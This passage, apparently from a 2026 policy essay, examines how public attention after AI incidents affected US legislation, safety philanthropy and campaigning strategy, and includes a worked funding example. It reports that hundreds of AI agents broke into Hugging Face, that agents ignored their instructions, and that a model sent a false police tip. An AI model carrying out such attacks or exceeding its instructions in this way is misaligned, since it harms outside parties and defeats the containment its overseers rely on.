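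Poor containment and bad conduct by the agents are separate problems, and an incident can involve both. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted whether better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. OpenAI evidently saw both problems, since it planned to tighten security and change how it trains its models.

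Nobody outside the company knows why the agents were willing to do this. METR later called for independent investigations into questions including whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, and said a full investigation could take months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. One of the three investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in their personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

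The two explanations favour different policies. If the main problem was containment, security standards and lawsuits may be enough, whereas a problem with the agents' conduct makes a stronger case for slowing development until researchers understand that conduct. California's suit follows the first explanation. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state doesn't need to show that anything like an AI society existed.

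### Whether the break-in opened a policy window

The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and, at the time, apparently unprecedented. The known damage was limited, but the break-in suggested that much worse was possible. It also mobilised groups on several sides, as Birkland would expect.

It fits less well in one respect, because the public and policymakers learned the story in stages. Hugging Face's first announcement named no culprit, and the figure of 700 agents came out six weeks after the attack. Further disclosures kept the subject in the news. In one that ABC News lists, an Anthropic model told to carry out example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it. Such a small error would probably not have been national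 news a year earlier.

Kingdon's three streams show why Congress did not act in September. The problem was on the front pages. But Johnson said that "nobody in the room knows yet" what a law should look like, although he also cited a 273-page report by a House task force from December 2024, according to Shutt (2026), in *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*. Proposals did exist. The difficulty was that there were several of them and none had enough support:

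- Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was almost a year old.
- The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had lost some Democrats and safety groups because it would have frozen state laws.
- Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on a bill based on one from the previous Congress, and had not released it.
- Senator John Kennedy wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, because he thought that anything larger would be "impossible" before the election.

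The politics stream was the weakest. Republicans controlled both chambers, and their president opposed regulation. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that some members of Congress had urged Johnson to cancel the coming recess because of the risks from AI. The House still left on 16 September for seven weeks of campaigning. That day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut".

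Kingdon's theory explains this reasonably well, but it would also have explained a new law. If Congress had passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill that month, the same facts would have looked like a clear case of a crisis helping to pass a proposal that was already prepared. The more useful finding is that the executive branch, which didn't need a vote, acted within weeks, as it had in 2023.

### What had changed by December

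| Area | Changed | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Three detailed frontier AI bills | No frontier safety law |
| White House | A task force and a deadline for outside audits | Preference for light regulation |
| Companies | Public support for pacing, and outside evaluators on site | Release of new frontier models |
| Courts | California's suit against OpenAI | No ruling on who is liable |
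| Safety money | An extra £120 million for Britain's institute | The American centre's $10 million, and Coefficient's forecast from May |

The bills had become much stronger since June. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how quickly the companies increase their models' capabilities. It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to take effect, longer than the time between GPT-5's launch and the break-in.

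Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. The election may therefore do more for these bills than the break-in did, though voters cared much more about the cost of living than about AI. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

The two episodes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of attention. The first came in a year with no national election, and the second came four months before one. By the second, the models were far more capable and some funders of safety work were richer. Safety money grew in both years, and governors signed frontier AI laws soon after both events, but in each case most of the work was done before the event. Both episodes are famous, which makes them a biased sample. A fairer test would compare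 how officials responded to these episodes with how they responded to incidents that few people heard about, such as the attempted hacks of Canada's national library.

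## Rival views on how funders and campaigners should use attention

In both episodes, much of the response relied on bills, budgets and people already in place when the news broke. Campaigners and funders disagree about how to act on this. Some want to greatly increase public demand, while others would rather work without it or prepare for the next event. A few critics think the attention itself does harm.

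### Campaigning in public

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, both want governments to stop companies building more powerful AI. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until it decided the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first.

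The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, now runs campaigns with names such as "Protect What's Human". It also pays people who make online content about AI safety. Manifund reports that the institute favours content on the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control.

These groups argue that AI companies will always have more money and better access to politicians than safety groups. A senator can ignore a think tank's memo more easily than thousands of constituents who might vote against her. This pressure works only if voters care enough about AI to change their votes, and so far few do, even among those who think it is likely to cause human extinction.

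Jain thinks public opinion can change quickly, and compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion in the United States, was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. The comparison suggests that voters react more to an event than to warnings about it, which is a problem for campaigners who warn of extinction, because they cannot wait for it to happen. Smaller incidents may be enough to change opinion, since AI rose quickly among voters' priorities after the Hugging Face break-in.

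A mass campaign could also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans, and they run all three states with frontier safety laws. If Republican voters came to see such laws as a Democratic project, Congress would rarely be able to pass one. The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid this by getting signatures from people as far apart as leading AI researchers and Steve Bannon. But a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting with the other party.

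Another danger is that a prediction comes true late, or seems to. Amodei's September warning gave six months only as an early possibility, so he won't have been wrong if rogue agents have not taken over the internet by the middle of March 2027. His opponents will probably say he was wrong anyway, just as David Sacks said after GPT-5 that "doomer narratives" were wrong. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mostly avoid this problem because their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about what would happen if a company built superintelligent AI, and gives no date.

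Some safety funders are wary of public campaigns too. The organisation that runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In a 2026 post, *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the fund's recommenders complains of confusing eligibility rules meant partly to limit the share of advocacy projects.

### Working through experts and officials

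Coefficient Giving has long backed a quieter approach, training people who understand AI and helping them into the places where decisions are made. Its chief executive's letter presents MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, as a success. Coefficient Giving says the programme accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Because the programme is so selective, it may partly be picking people who would have entered the field anyway.

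The argument for this approach is that officials with the right knowledge remain in their jobs after press attention fades, and can write technical rules that protesters would not think to ask for. California's frontier AI law offers some support, since it relies on the kind of transparency that an expert report had recommended.

But expertise is not much use without political will. Like Britain's institute, the American testing centre employs people who can examine dangerous models, but it has had much less money and political support.

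Quiet influence can also look sinister once a journalist reports it, whereas a public campaign at least makes its demands openly. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was funding an organisation that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a billionaire was shaping policy through people voters had never heard of.

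Experts who depend on access may also soften what they say to avoid losing it, a pressure that METR's staff acknowledged in their report on the break-in. A group like PauseAI doesn't face this pressure because it has no such access.

### Preparing for the next event

If policy windows are as short as Kingdon thought, people need to draft laws and train staff before one opens. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that organisations need time to grow before they can use larger sums well. It applies the same reasoning to global health, where it is speeding up its spending partly to create opportunities that later donors can expand (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

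The investigation of the break-in shows the value of having an organisation ready. The outside investigators published their findings about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. One of them came from Redwood Research. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A donor who waited until the disclosure to look for a research laboratory to fund could not have had one working in time.

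This favours steady funding, or even countercyclical funding, in which donors give more when public attention is low and other money is scarce. Private donors are well placed to do this because they have fewer constraints than governments and businesses. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient with Moskovitz, pointed out in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders.

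Some new arrangements make it easy for donors to avoid long-term commitments. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors can share the cost of a grant, lets them join or leave at any time and commit nothing in advance. That may attract cautious new donors, but a charity can't safely rely on such funding to hire someone for three years.

Funders and campaigners can also prepare for the wrong event. A bill drafted in 2023 to regulate chatbots would have barely applied to 1,200 agents exchanging messages, so somebody has to keep paying to revise the drafts. Having drafts is not enough either, since Congress had several in September 2026 and passed none of them.

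### Steady money and bursts: a worked example

Suppose a donor has $24 million for a policy group. Serious AI incidents happen at the start of year 1 and the start of year 4, and politicians stay interested for six months after each. The donor can give $4 million a year for six years, or $12 million immediately after each incident. The example also assumes that:

- each employee costs $200,000 a year
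- new employees start six months after the first money arrives, and the group saves the money until then
- they spend their first six months learning the job
- the group spends each burst over one year, and nobody leaves before the money runs out

| | Steady funding | Two bursts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 20 people for six years | 60 people for one year, twice |
| Paid work | 120 person-years | 120 person-years |
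| Time spent learning | 10 person-years | 60 person-years |
| Useful work | 110 person-years | 60 person-years |
| Useful work in the six months after the second incident | 10 person-years | None |

Both plans pay for the same amount of work, but the bursts pay for training two large teams that soon disband. The second team also starts just as politicians lose interest. (After the first incident, neither plan has anyone in place.)

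The assumed hiring delay is realistic for a small organisation. The policy nonprofit Balsa Research received enough money in late 2025 to expand and hired a full-time analyst in May 2026, according to its letter in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But others grow faster. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, went from 6 to 20 staff in six months.

The result depends heavily on how long hiring and learning take. If each took one month, the second burst would produce 20 person-years of useful work while politicians were still interested, twice as much as steady funding would. The donor could also tell the group to use each burst to keep 20 people for three years, which would remove nearly all the disadvantage of funding in bursts. A large multi-year grant made at a peak of publicity can therefore be a good way to fund steady work.

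### Distrusting the attention

Critics mainly complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who calls such coverage "AI panic". She argues that journalists emphasise possible extinction and pay less attention to discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Nielsen also quotes Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who asked why the same news organisations hype AI in every boom without looking up what they wrote decades earlier.

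Others suspect the donors' motives. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. If so, that is a reason to object if a few rich people decide what society should do about the warnings, though the warnings could still be true.

Many critics add that frightening stories advertise the products. This is plausible for only some warnings. A bank that reads that Anthropic's Mythos can find flaws in every major operating system may well want to buy it, but is unlikely to want an agent that ignores its instructions and attacks another company. Advertising also cannot explain the warnings from PauseAI and MIRI, which have no AI product to sell and want companies to stop developing stronger AI.

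Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction from AI make people less worried about its present harms. Researchers could check whether money gets diverted by seeing if foundations cut their grants for work on bias or privacy after they began funding work on catastrophic risk.

Safety donors have also begun to pay for news coverage. A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on journalism about AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The money could pay for careful reporting that newspapers can't afford, but readers may reasonably wonder whether the donor's priorities affected the choice of stories. Such funding also makes it harder to study whether attention leads to safety funding, because safety funding may now produce some of the attention.

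### Too much money at once

Even people who welcome new donors worry about how quickly the field can use their money. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard", Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Pollard. Chuzeville modelled a scenario in which funders would build up about $20 billion between 2028 and 2032 that AI safety organisations could not yet use responsibly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had trouble with much smaller sums in 2026. It had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round, but recommended more than twice the upper figure after Moskovitz joined as a second funder. The round's "Freedom Track" reached $31.2 million, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The fund received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025.

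*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the fund's recommenders, describes a request to score 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. It also describes faulty software and a five-month wait between the application deadline and the funding decisions. The fund's operator replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and that applicants had received over $8 million in faster grants that April and May.

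In September the operator's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some projects that evaluators had recommended did not get their grants because the operator declined to handle them. According to Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company can refuse a grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. It set up the panel to get outside advice on disputed cases. In October the fund withdrew another recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

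The sudden influx of money explains only part of the problem. Faulty software and unclear rules would have caused trouble with a small budget too, and the recommender's post appeared before the fund had settled the final total. But such faults do more harm when more applicants are waiting and more money depends on the decisions.

It is harder to establish whether sudden money leads to weak projects. According to Manifund, reviewers in one small 2026 round endorsed only 91 of 581 applications, which suggests that many were weak. But the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects, so with more money the round could have funded at least 58 others that reviewers had endorsed, without lowering its standards.

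Large grants are riskier. Coefficient says it has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results. It has also cut the approvals needed for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is founding. Speed helps when an opportunity is short-lived, but it leaves less time to find a proposal's flaws.

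### Donors who own AI shares

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies because some important safety work happens in businesses. By default, it gives the shares away. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the charity still needs donations because the shares won't produce cash for some time.

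This policy deals with the clearest conflict of interest, but Coefficient may still want companies it has backed to succeed. The policy also covers only Coefficient's own investments, not the stake in Anthropic that Tuna and Moskovitz already had. Pollard reports that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but they have not disclosed which nonprofit.

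Giving up profits from AI does not protect safety budgets from a crash in AI companies' value. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being scrutinized. Chen (2026), the co-founder of Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI.

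Another of Chen's commenters thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety money could be worth much less if AI had stalled. That would be true if the technology had stopped improving, but not if investors had only overpaid for companies whose models kept getting better.

A crash in AI share prices would also make it hard for donors to keep funding work when attention is low. A foundation that holds $1 billion in AI shares and spends $100 million a year has enough for ten years at a constant share price, but only two after an 80% fall. To keep its grants steady, it would have to sell many of the shares while AI companies were still popular.
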